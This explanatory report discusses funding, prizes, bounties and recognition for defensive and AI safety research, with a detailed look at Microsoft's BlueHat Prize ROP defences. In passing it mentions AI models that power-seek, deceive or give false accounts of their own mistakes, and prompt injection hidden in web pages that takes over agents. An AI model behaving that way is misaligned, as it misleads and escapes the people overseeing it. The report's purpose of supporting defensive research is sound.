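# How companies can reward defensive and safety research with funding, prizes and recognition

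## Why defensive and safety work earns less reward

Defensive research is work that prevents, detects or limits attacks on computer systems, including AI systems, or repairs the damage they cause. For example, an engineer might rewrite the part of a web browser that opens images so that a malicious image can no longer take over the user's computer. Safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended goals. An example is a study of how often a chatbot gives false accounts of its own mistakes and what training reduces this.

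Defensive and safety research overlap when somebody attacks an AI system to misuse it. A filter that catches attempts to trick a chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus counts as both. The browser repair is defensive work that has nothing to do with AI, while safety research also covers AI models that malfunction or pursue the wrong goal with no attacker involved.

Companies depend on defensive and safety work, much of which is done elsewhere, at universities, non-profits and security firms. They have four main ways to reward outsiders. A grant is money or resources that a company gives before the work is done, based on a proposal. A prize pays for a result, either one that meets a goal the sponsor announced in advance (an inducement prize, such as Microsoft's BlueHat Prize for new defences) or useful work that somebody has already finished (a retroactive prize). A bounty is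 a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a flaw, whether an ordinary security flaw (a bug bounty) or harmful AI behaviour (a safety bounty). Recognition gives people credit, status or career advancement, with little or no money.

A company can also reward defensive work by its own employees. It can tie pay to harm prevented as well as to products shipped, promote people for defensive work on the same terms as for new features, and assign more staff to defensive teams. It can also reserve computing time for safety experiments, which often need the same scarce chips as the next product.

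### Four causes of under-reward

The case for these incentives rests on the claim that prevention earns less than it is worth. One reason to expect this is that most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, which economists call a positive externality. If a repair to widely used free software costs $1 million and saves a hundred companies $50,000 each, it is worth $5 million in total, but no single company gains enough to pay for it alone. A method that stops AI models from helping with a biological weapon has the same problem, because it protects the public and rivals can use it for free once its inventor publishes it.

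Success is also hard to see, because it means that something did not happen. If a company has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year and a defence halves that chance, the probability of ten years without a breach rises from about 60% to 78%. A decade without a breach is therefore weak evidence that the defence worked, and the engineer who built it has less to show at a promotion review than a colleague who can report how many people use a new feature.

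Defence research also carries a heavier burden of proof. In the position paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) describes an attack's claim as existential (the system fails in at least one case) and a defence's claim as implicitly universal. A researcher can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model in favourable conditions, and every newly released model offers another target. A researcher who proposes a defence has to show that it works across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models much less useful. Somebody may still break it a year later. Defending a system can also cost more than attacking it. Zhang gives the example of stealing a neural network through physical side channels, which are signals that leak from the hardware. An attacker can do this in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment,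 while the defender may have to redesign the chip.

The last cause is specific to AI companies, which sell capability. Some safety research would make their products less appealing to customers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to acquire money or influence as a means to other goals. Curbing it could also curb the persistent planning that makes an AI agent worth buying. The paper also identifies a legal deterrent, since a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own product may be easier to sue for negligence.

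### Do attacks really outnumber defences?

Practitioners have complained for years that defensive work earns less reward. In 2017, the security firm NCC Group's *Making defense as rewarding as offense* called published research "offense heavy" and contrasted the attacker who breaks in and leaves as a hero with the defender who struggles with budgets and office politics. This is one firm's opinion, and counts published since then support it only in part.

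Zhang classified the works cited in 16 papers that systematise parts of AI security and found 644 on attack and 518 on defence, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. A further 21 surveys gave an average ratio of 2.15 to 1, but this probably overstates the imbalance. Zhang could compute a ratio for only 15 of the surveys, and a survey with five attack papers per defence paper raises an average of ratios much more than one with five defence papers per attack paper lowers it. The average numbers of papers, 42 on attack and 29 on defence, give a ratio nearer 1.4 to 1.

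The first figure also depends heavily on which papers are included. Together, the 16 papers cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.4 to 1, counting a work once for each paper that cites it. Excluding one paper on black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, lowers the ratio to 1.1. Excluding instead a paper on certified robustness (mathematical guarantees that a model withstands certain attacks), which cites 162 defences, raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.9.

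Differences between research communities look more reliable. At the four main academic security conferences, Zhang's sample has between 1.95 and 3.5 attack papers for each defence paper. At NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, the large general conferences on machine learning and AI, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. Computer vision leans heavily towards attack. An older survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), found a similar split among more than 400 papers. About 74% of those at machine-learning conferences dealt with defence, compared with 40% at vision conferences.

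A much larger count, *Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2024), found more defensive talks than offensive ones at nine of ten security conferences, including the four academic conferences where Zhang found a lean towards attack. It used a language model to label 9,728 abstracts from 2014 to 2022 as offensive, defensive or neutral, and the labels agreed with human ones in 92% of a sample of 264. The exception was DEFCON, a gathering of hackers, where 64% of talks were offensive and 15% defensive.

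Both results can be right, because Walter and colleagues counted talks on all of computer security, while Zhang counted only AI papers that later surveys cited. AI security research may focus more on attacks than security research in general does, or survey writers may be more likely to cite attack papers, which would itself be a form of unequal recognition. Comparing how often conferences accept attack and defence submissions would test the premise most directly, but neither study does this.

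Even a real imbalance might be harmless. Zhang considers the view that a young field should map threats before building defences, but replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was maturing. That reply is weaker than it looks, because a gap in raw numbers widens in any growing field whose ratio stays the same. A stronger objection is that many defences already exist, but too few people turn them into something organisations can install and maintain. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, and notes that companies often keep their working defences private, so the public record understates them. Walter and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of such a shortage, finding that maintenance received the least attention of all the defensive topics in the standard framework they used.

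### Safety's share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University points out that AI safety research has no authoritative definition, and its measured share of AI research depends a good deal on the definition used. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a very broad one and estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Those articles did well on citations, the usual academic measure, averaging 28 each against 16 for AI articles overall. A few famous papers could account for much of that difference, but it still counts against the idea that safety researchers in general go without credit.

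More recent figures show rapid growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, defining safety narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, but the growth was very uneven. Interpretability (the study of how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk accounted for 28 papers altogether. That count understates the work done, because conference proceedings leave out company reports, where many tests for dangerous capabilities appear. Still, the difference suggests that an academic career in safety is easiest to build in the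 areas with the most papers.

Silva's main concern is racial harm. None of the safety papers mentioned Black communities in its abstract. Some papers did show that toxicity filters and similar safeguards harm speakers of African American English, but their authors presented them as ethics research. A sponsor that adopts the narrow definition of safety in its scheme's rules will exclude such work, perhaps without noticing.

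*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up a larger share of companies' generative AI papers (255 of 1,272, or 20%) than of academic ones (438 of 3,140, or 14%) between January 2020 and March 2025. The company papers clustered in alignment and pre-release testing, and few dealt with risks after release. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found that the share of safety research was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. However, it judged each publication by its title alone, and Anthropic's fall may only mean that its product teams now publish more.

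### The 2024 review of company research

Paper counts don't explain why companies study some topics and neglect others. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to explain this. They searched company websites and a preprint server for work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept the 80 papers about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to a single topic. They then used their own reasoning to judge whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product gave a company reason to pursue each topic. The table summarizes the paper counts and these judgments.

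| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model's internal workings | 19 | Attracts talent; may help with rules on explainable decisions |
| Robustness: acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens high-stakes markets; avoids public embarrassment |
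| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Satisfies regulators; supports claims of safety |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Danger lies mostly in the future; remedies may limit the product |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more reliable, though some methods are still theoretical |
| Safety by design: building AI on intrinsically safer principles | 2 | Long-term and speculative; no early gain in usefulness |
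| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents leaks of personal data |
| Model organisms: building small models that misbehave, for study | 1 | May alarm the public, invite regulation and create liability |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Blame for a failure is hard to assign |
| Control: limiting the damage that a model with bad goals can do | 0 | Little publicity value, but could widen safe deployment |

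Delaney and colleagues identified model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as topics with few papers and little prospect of stronger company interest. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Their counts exclude unpublished research, and their search missed some relevant DeepMind work on interacting systems. Incentives also did not fully determine what companies studied, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms despite the reasons against doing so. The conclusion about multi-agent safety may be the most outdated, because Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to matter more as companies built more autonomous systems.

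### Which work needs an incentive

Some defensive and safety work already pays well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots far more helpful. Robustness is profitable because hospitals and carmakers will not buy a system that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary security also has a large market. Walter and colleagues found that the Black Hat conference had more than 170 sponsors in an average year, and that security vendors were the main sponsors of such industry events. A prize or grant for work of this kind would mostly fund what a company was going to do anyway, and it invites safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product progress as safety progress.

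The reward gap is clearest for repair and maintenance, especially of software that many companies share and none owns, and for the engineering that turns a published defence into one that people install. New defences published for everyone to use are also under-rewarded, though less so, and the problem seems worse in the security and vision communities than in general machine learning. In AI safety, the neglected work is more specific and includes research whose benefits are years away, such as safety by design, and research on failures that no single company would take the blame for.

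Work that could embarrass the company paying for it, such as model organisms and rigorous evaluations, also earns less reward. Companies publish plenty of evaluations, but Delaney and colleagues warn that a company has an interest in tests that its own models can pass. Outside evaluators who depend on the company for contracts may share that interest, so the incentive has to reward finding problems and leave the evaluator free to report them.

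Researchers may avoid a topic because they think it will not work, so a low paper count alone does not show that the topic deserves funding. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the promise of each approach out of their review, so a company has to judge that separately before it offers money.

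## Choosing between a grant, a prize, a bounty and an award

After choosing which work to reward, a company has to decide what to pay for and when. A grant pays for effort, while inducement prizes and bounties pay only for success, so the choice affects who takes part and who loses money when the work fails. An award here means a retroactive prize or other recognition.

### Five questions to answer first

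The company should first ask whether it can state the goal in advance. An inducement prize needs a precise goal, such as "Block 95% of a hidden set of attacks on this chatbot while refusing at most 1% of harmless requests." "Find out why models deceive their users" is too vague for one, because nobody yet knows what an answer would look like. For a bounty, the sponsor only has to describe a type of flaw. A retroactive prize needs no goal, but researchers can't count on winning one, so it may not change what they work on. A grant can also work with a vague goal if the company trusts the researcher to refine it.

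A clear goal may still be expensive to check. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes 18 concrete milestones for AI research, but it also recommends randomised trials or similarly strict tests before anyone widely deploys AI in high-stakes fields. Such a test could easily cost more than the prize. Reports of flaws are usually cheaper to check, because the company can repeat the attack to see whether it works. A defence is harder to check because it has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which is one reason bounties suit reports of flaws better than defences.

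TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, rewards contestants for finding flaws in each other's code. Contestants have 15 minutes to attack rival programs, gaining 50 points for each one they break and losing 25 for each failed attempt. TopCoder then runs every entry through hundreds of automatic test cases, including any attacks that worked. A contest for AI defences could use similar rules, which give the people best placed to find a weakness a reason to look for it.

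The choice also depends on whether researchers can pay their own costs until the reward arrives. Somebody who looks for website flaws in the evenings usually can, but AI safety work is often more expensive. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that research on safety flaws in large AI models takes a lot of time and resources, and that the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to install. A prize for such work will mostly attract people who already have a salary and access to computers.

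The choice also depends on whether the company can recognise good researchers beforehand. If it can, it can give them grants, but otherwise a prize lets strangers put themselves forward. In 2000, the Canadian mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help in finding gold at a poorly performing mine in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part, and the contest led to 44 productive new targets. Famous contests are a biased sample, since few people write about the ones that found nothing. Evidence from InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems, is somewhat broader. Jeppesen and Lakhani found in 2010 that solvers there were more likely to succeed when the problem lay further from their own field. A company that invites only recognised specialists would miss such people.

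Finally, the choice depends on whether the company wants one solution or many findings. One good method for detecting stolen model weights may be enough, and a second team that invents the same method adds little. But each security flaw needs its own repair, so a bounty for every flaw works better than a single prize for the best one, which would give researchers little reason to report the others.

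### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a new defence and ten teams could try to build it. The numbers here are invented. Each team would need $100,000 and has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. Grants to all ten would cost $1 million. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the company has about a 65% chance of at least one success.

Suppose the company instead offers a prize, paid to one successful team, chosen at random if several succeed. The teams must cover their own costs. If all ten enter, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so each has a 6.5% chance of winning the prize. A team that cares only about its average return will enter if 6.5% of the prize is at least $100,000, which requires a prize of about $1.54 million. The company pays this 65% of the time, so its expected cost is $1 million, the same as for the grants.

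A $1 million prize would do much worse, even though it sounds like the same budget. A single team has a 10% chance of winning, so its expected winnings of $100,000 just cover its costs. If a second team enters, each team's chance of collecting the prize falls to 9.5%, and its expected winnings of $95,000 no longer cover its costs. The prize therefore attracts only one team and gives the company a 10% chance of a solution. The company's expected cost is only $100,000, but it gets far less research than it probably intended.

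A company that wants every working solution could offer a bounty of $1 million for each one. A team's expected winnings then don't depend on how many others enter, so all ten enter. On average one succeeds, so the expected cost is again $1 million. But the company takes on a new risk, a 26% chance that two or more teams succeed and it owes at least $2 million.

| Scheme | Teams at work | Chance of at least one success | Expected cost | Most the company could pay |
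|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten grants of $100,000 | 10 | 65% | $1 million | $1 million |
| One prize of $1.54 million | 10 | 65% | $1 million | $1.54 million |
| One prize of $1 million | 1 | 10% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 million for each success | 10 | 65% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Ten grants, but half the teams drift to other work | 5 | 41% | $1 million | $1 million |

The last row shows the main weakness of grants. If five of the ten teams take the money and drift to work that interests them more, the chance of a solution falls to 41% and the company still pays $1 million. It would need twenty grants, for a total of $2 million, to get back to 65%. Paying half of each grant at the start and the rest on evidence of progress would save $250,000, but would raise the chance of success only if it also kept some teams on the task. A team competing for a prize has no reason to drift, because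 it's spending its own money.

Prizes have another advantage if teams know their own abilities better than the company does. Suppose that five of the teams have a 20% chance of success, the other five have none, and only the teams know which are which. Ten grants would give a 67% chance of success for $1 million. A prize of about $744,000 would attract only the five capable teams and give the same chance at an expected cost of $500,000. If the company could identify the capable teams itself, it could fund only those five, which would also give a 67% chance and save $500,000 compared with ten grants.

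### Risk aversion and lack of savings

Grants and prizes come out equal only if teams value a 6.5% chance of $1.54 million the same as $100,000 in hand, and few people do. A team that enters will lose its $100,000 more than nine times out of ten, and a small group can't enter enough contests for its wins and losses to average out.

If each team wants expected winnings of $150,000 before it will risk $100,000, the company has to raise the prize to $2.3 million, which brings its expected cost to $1.5 million. The same money would fund fifteen grants, which would give a 79% chance of success if there were five more teams of equal quality. With the prize, the company is in effect paying the teams to take on a risk that it could bear more cheaply itself.

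Lack of savings is a harder limit. If only four of the ten teams can find $100,000, the chance of success can't exceed 34%, however large the prize. Outside investors might back a team in return for a share of the winnings, but like the company, they would struggle to tell good teams from bad. Large firms and well-funded laboratories can absorb the loss, so a big prize with high entry costs tends to favour organisations the company already knows, which defeats one of the main reasons for running a prize.

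The company could combine grants with a prize by giving each of the ten teams $50,000 to enter and offering a prize of about $768,000. The expected cost is still $1 million, and each team risks half as much of its own money. But some teams may enter for the $50,000 and do little work, so the company has to screen them. The company could also split the prize. Theoretical work on contests generally favours a single prize when contestants are equally able and indifferent to risk, and several prizes when they differ in ability and dislike risk. Most groups of researchers seem closer to the second case.

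### How many contestants to admit

In the example, teams only choose whether to enter, but rivals may also affect how hard each entrant tries. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) explain that each extra contestant lowers everyone's chance of winning, which weakens their incentive to work, but also gives the sponsor another chance of an exceptional solution.

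*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this trade-off on TopCoder's regular contests between 2001 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed in virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Several rooms worked on the same problems at once, and their sizes varied because the number of entrants was not always a multiple of 20 and some entrants did not show up. This let the researchers compare rooms that had the same problem but different numbers of rivals, while adjusting for contestants' skill. Their sample had 645 problems and 9,661 contests, with each contest defined as one room working on one problem.

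Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The top score fell by 0.9 points, indistinguishable from no change. For a sponsor that will use only the best entry, the extra chance of an exceptional solution roughly offset the loss of effort.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution method. On these, each extra competitor lowered the top score by 5.5 points. Problems that combined several fields were less predictable, and on these an extra competitor raised the top score by about 2.2 points. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that open entry suits highly uncertain problems. They give no margin of error for the 2.2-point gain, so it is safer to conclude only that extra competitors do no harm on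 such problems.

A later paper, *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's model and shows that some highly expert contestants may work harder when more rivals enter, because they have a better opponent to beat. The TopCoder data show little sign of this. High scores fell more than low ones as rooms grew, although they also had further to fall.

These findings apply best to short contests with automatic scoring, such as a weekend challenge to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A company could open such a contest to everyone if it doesn't know which approach will work, and invite a handful of teams if the method is well known. Boudreau and colleagues also suggest that organisers might withhold the number of participants, so that a large field discourages fewer of them.

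The evidence is much weaker for a defence that takes a year to build. TopCoder's contestants could not choose to invest more money or hire more people, and nearly all rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, so the study can't be used to compare a contest between two teams with one between two hundred. It also provides little evidence on how large a prize should be. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and rivals had much the same effect with or without it. Many contestants cared about their public ratings, which employers such as Google and Microsoft used in hiring.

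### What it costs to move researchers to a new topic

A company that wants more work on a neglected topic, such as the risks from AI systems interacting, has to draw researchers away from other topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. The NIH lets scientists propose most projects, but it also issues calls for work on particular topics. Each call sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow subject, according to *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers's summary of the research for a London School of Economics blog.

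Myers studied 453 such calls from 2006 to 2009. He estimated how much a scientist's decision to apply depended on the money on offer and on how closely the call matched the scientist's earlier work. Scientists mostly answered calls close to their existing work. The money also affected their decisions, but much less, as a chart from the study published by the American Economic Association shows.

The best-known dollar figure comes from the abstract of a 2018 draft, which appeared in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which the abstract calls a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a rise from about $330,000 to $1.3 million. The published version's abstract gives no dollar figure and says only that a small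 change of direction requires a substantial amount of money.

The two versions also differ on whether the money is well spent. In 2018 Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. By 2020 he had found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost. Targeted calls can therefore be worthwhile even if persuading scientists to pursue them is expensive.

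A company should not use the $1 million figure in its own budget. Switching subjects is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine, because a machine-learning researcher can often start on a new question with the same computers and software, while biomedical scientists have laboratories, animals and trained staff that suit one line of work. Expertise and reputation still tie people to their subjects in both fields. Students who have not yet chosen a speciality may be cheaper to attract than the established scientists who apply for NIH grants. For reports of software flaws, Google's increase in its bounties (see the section on bounties) is a closer guide to how people respond to money.

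A call for proposals will mainly attract people who already work on similar problems, so the company should look for related fields and describe the problem in their terms. A call on interacting AI systems might reach more people if it also described the problem as one of auctions, traffic control or computer networks. These applicants may have planned similar work anyway, in which case the company pays for research it would have got free.

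This also limits what a larger prize can do. InnoCentive's successful outsiders found problems that fit their existing knowledge, so they did not need to become experts in a new subject. A contest is a good way to find such people, but a poor way to persuade a specialist to spend three years learning a new field, because the specialist would bear both the burden of switching and the risk of losing.

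### Long grants that tolerate failure

Researchers are sometimes right to ignore the plan, although the worked example treats drift as a loss. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on the third, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it.

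*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. A standard NIH grant usually lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, selected people rather than projects. Its investigators typically had five years of funding, a lenient first review, detailed feedback from leading scientists, and two more years of reduced support if the institute did not renew them.

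The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. HHMI did not choose at random, so the researchers removed scientists with no close match in the other group and gave more weight to those who resembled HHMI's choices in earlier publications, funding and other respects. This left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 others. The researchers then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

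HHMI funding increased the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in their field by 97%. The investigators also had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that the scientists took bigger risks, and would be harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well. The investigators' output diverged from the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment.

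The result has two weaknesses. The statistical adjustment can't account for unmeasured differences, such as a taste for risky projects that HHMI's judges noticed in an interview. HHMI investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues think the funding's terms explain most of the gain, but they can't fully separate the terms from the amount.

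The study supports companies giving long grants to a few outstanding people working on uncertain problems, such as building AI on intrinsically safer principles. It offers no evidence for removing deadlines from routine work, where the company knows what it wants and can tell whether it has been achieved. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that HHMI's feedback takes a lot of expert reviewers' time.

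Companies may find long-term funding harder to commit to than to pay for. In the theory behind the study, researchers explore more when the funder promises not to drop them after early failures, even if dropping them would later look sensible. A company that reviews its budget every year can't make that promise convincingly unless it pays in advance or hands the money to an independent body. Its interests may also change before the research is finished. A project that needs five years to show results could finish long after the AI systems it was meant to protect are out of use.

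### Matching the answers to an instrument

The five questions will rarely all point to the same instrument. When the answers conflict, the question about researchers' costs should usually come first, because a team that can't afford to enter can't compete for a prize. A company can do more about the other obstacles. It can pay for a better test, hire reviewers who know the field, or start with small grants to find out which goal is worth a prize. It can also add public credit to any of these schemes at little cost. The evidence on medals and status appears in the later discussion of research careers.

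| Instrument | Can the company state the goal in advance? | Can it check success cheaply? | Can researchers pay their own costs? | Does it know who is good? | One solution or many findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for a project | Roughly | Not necessarily | No | Yes | Either |
| Long grant to a person | No | No, or only after years | No | Yes, very well | Either |
| Inducement prize | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One, or a few |
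| Inducement prize with entry grants | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Well enough to screen entrants | One, or a few |
| Bounty | Only the type of flaw | Yes, for each report | Yes | No | Many |
| Award for finished work | No | Yes, once the work is in use | Yes, or somebody else has paid | Not until the results are out | Either |

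## Prizes for new defences

A company offering a prize for a new defence has to choose a target, write the winning criteria, find judges and settle who will own the result. It also has to plan how the winning defence will reach users, and test it again once attackers have studied it. Microsoft took most of these steps with its BlueHat Prize of 2011–12. The contest concerned ordinary software rather than AI, but other researchers have since attacked the winning ideas and published their results.

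### Choosing the target

In August 2011, Microsoft offered $200,000 for the best new way to stop attackers from exploiting memory-safety flaws, and $50,000 for the runner-up. A typical example is a buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data than fits into a stretch of memory and overwrites whatever comes next. Microsoft said it wanted to reward ways of blocking entire classes of attack rather than reports of single bugs. Unlike a fix for a single bug, a good general defence also makes it harder to exploit flaws that nobody has found yet.

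Other companies had begun to pay for reports of individual flaws, and many people expected Microsoft to follow. Katie Moussouris, a Microsoft security strategist, explained why it took a different approach. Microsoft had studied what researchers did with the flaws they found. Many of them wanted recognition as well as money. Buyers who wanted flaws for attacks paid far more than those who wanted them repaired, and 90% of the people who privately reported flaws to Microsoft came straight to the company instead of selling through a broker. Buyers for flaws already existed, but in Moussouris's view nobody was paying for defence on any scale.

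The 90% figure leaves out everyone who sold a flaw to an attacker or kept it secret, so it can't show that researchers in general cared little about money. It also doesn't show that offering $200,000 would produce good defences. If researchers want recognition, the publicity may have attracted them as much as the cash. Moussouris (2012) later described the aim as offering both fame and fortune.

A company that wants to protect AI agents could offer a prize for stopping a class of attack, such as instructions hidden in a web page that take over an agent when it reads the page. A winning defence might still work after attackers reworded their instructions. A prize for blocking 500 known malicious web pages would mostly reward entrants for recognising those pages.

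Some worthwhile subjects are not ready for a prize. Cuéllar and colleagues propose a workable procedure for auditing AI systems as one milestone, because existing frameworks are often vague about which tests an auditor must run and what the auditor must report. A prize for the best audit can't be judged fairly until someone has defined a good audit. For subjects with too little existing research, they recommend research centres lasting three to five years, which could also define success for a related prize. They would bar the organisation that runs a centre from competing for the related prize.

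### Writing the winning criteria

The BlueHat rules gave 30% of the marks to practicality, 30% to robustness and 40% to impact (Microsoft, 2012). A practical defence had to run quickly, leave existing programs working and suit large-scale use. Robustness meant how hard it would be for an attacker to get around the defence. For impact, the judges asked whether the entry solved an important problem and added much to the protections Microsoft already had.

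A weighted average like this can reward a defence that fails at its main job. Suppose one entry scores 9 out of 10 for practicality, 3 for robustness and 6 for impact. Its total is 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.0. A slower but much stronger defence that scores 2, 8 and 6 gets only 5.4, so the company pays for the defence that attackers will soon get around. The rules could prevent this by requiring at least 5 on each criterion. Neither entry would then win, and the company could keep the prize money or extend the contest.

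A minimum standard may put off some entrants, because they could come first and still win nothing. AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests in 2022–23, tried to be open about this risk. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000, but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000 and that only exceptional entries would get more. They asked for ideas on two problems in AI safety. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches its trainers' wishes during training but departs from them later. The other was corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down.

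The organisers received 118 entries. AI Alignment Awards reported that seven entries won between $5,000 and $16,000 each, and five more received $1,000. The organisers had given fair warning, but when a sponsor's largest payment is less than a sixth of its headline figure, researchers may take its next headline figure less seriously.

An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, erred in the other direction. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that they had planned to pay $5,000, but received more than 40 entries in two months and liked them enough to pay six winners a total of $15,000. A reserve fund for unexpectedly good entries costs nothing if none arrive, but the company should announce it in advance because entrants can't respond to money they don't know about.

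When a defence repairs a flaw, tests can replace some of this judgement. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge until 2025 with contributions from companies. It scored entries on repairing flaws as well as finding them, which gave entrants a reason to work on repairs.

### The three BlueHat finalists

Microsoft received 20 entries in eight months. All three finalists had designed defences against return-oriented programming (ROP), a technique in which attackers misuse code already in a program when the operating system refuses to run code they have planted.

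Most programs are made up of functions, which are routines that other parts of the program can call. When a function finishes, a return instruction sends the processor back to the code that called it, using an address stored in a part of memory called the stack. An attacker who can overwrite those addresses can send the processor to a fragment of existing code somewhere else. If that fragment also ends in a return instruction, the attacker can send the processor on to another, and so assemble a harmful program out of legitimate code.

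Vasilis Pappas, a PhD student at Columbia University, won the $200,000 prize for kBouncer, which detects return-oriented programming (ROP) attacks. A legitimate return normally lands just after an instruction that called a function, while the returns in the ROP attacks of the time often landed elsewhere. Some Intel processors can keep a short log of a program's latest jumps. When the program asks the operating system to do something, kBouncer reads the log and checks that every return landed just after a call. The check is fast because the processor does the recording. But the log held only 16 jumps on the processors of the time, so an attacker could push the suspicious returns out of it by making enough innocent-looking ones before the check.

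Ivan Fratric won $50,000 for ROPGuard, which runs several checks whenever a program calls one of a few critical functions, such as the one that sets whether code in a region of memory can run. One check tests whether the function will return to a place just after a call, and another tests whether the stack is still where it should be. ROPGuard is fast because it checks only these functions. However, an attacker can avoid the checks by calling a lower-level function that does the same job, and two of the checks would have caused problems for some legitimate programs.

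Jared DeMott's entry, /ROP, uses a list of every place a program may legitimately return to. The operating system checks each return against the list and stops the program if the destination is not on it. Programs execute return instructions constantly, so interrupting every one would make the computer much slower. DeMott came third and received an unexpected $10,000 in cash. Microsoft paid a total of $260,000 in cash, an average of $13,000 per entry received, and gave each finalist a software subscription that it valued at $10,000.

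According to Microsoft's *Technical Analysis of the Top BlueHat Prize Submissions* (2012), the judges expected all three defences to have a moderate impact, but did not expect kBouncer or ROPGuard to remain robust for long. They thought attackers could usually get around kBouncer with low to moderate effort. They considered /ROP harder to beat, since doing so would have taken more skill than the ROP attacks then in circulation showed, but too slow to deploy. The criteria seem to have favoured the practical entries over the one that was hardest to beat, much as in the invented example.

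### Choosing the judges

The BlueHat judges came from Microsoft's Windows team, its research division and its security engineering centre. An internal panel like this knows better than outsiders what the company can build into its own product, but it may undervalue ideas that would mainly help other companies' users. If a company wants a defence that protects many developers' AI models, some of the judges should come from outside the company.

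Outside experts can also share a bias. One critic of the AI Alignment Awards objected that its more experienced judges belonged to a small group who thought only a scientific revolution could make AI safe, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. The critic also thought it was really an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend professional researchers. A panel whose members were known to disagree would have answered the first complaint. Requiring an experiment or a proof might have answered the second, but would have excluded people who had only an idea.

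Judges will struggle to tell from a written design how well a defence resists attack. Microsoft's judges identified likely weaknesses by reasoning, but reported no attempt to exploit them. A company could reserve part of its prize budget to pay people to attack the entries. With $300,000, for example, it might offer $200,000 to the winner and up to $100,000 to people who break the finalists' entries before the judges decide. The attackers should know exactly how each defence works, because real attackers will eventually find out.

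### Settling ownership

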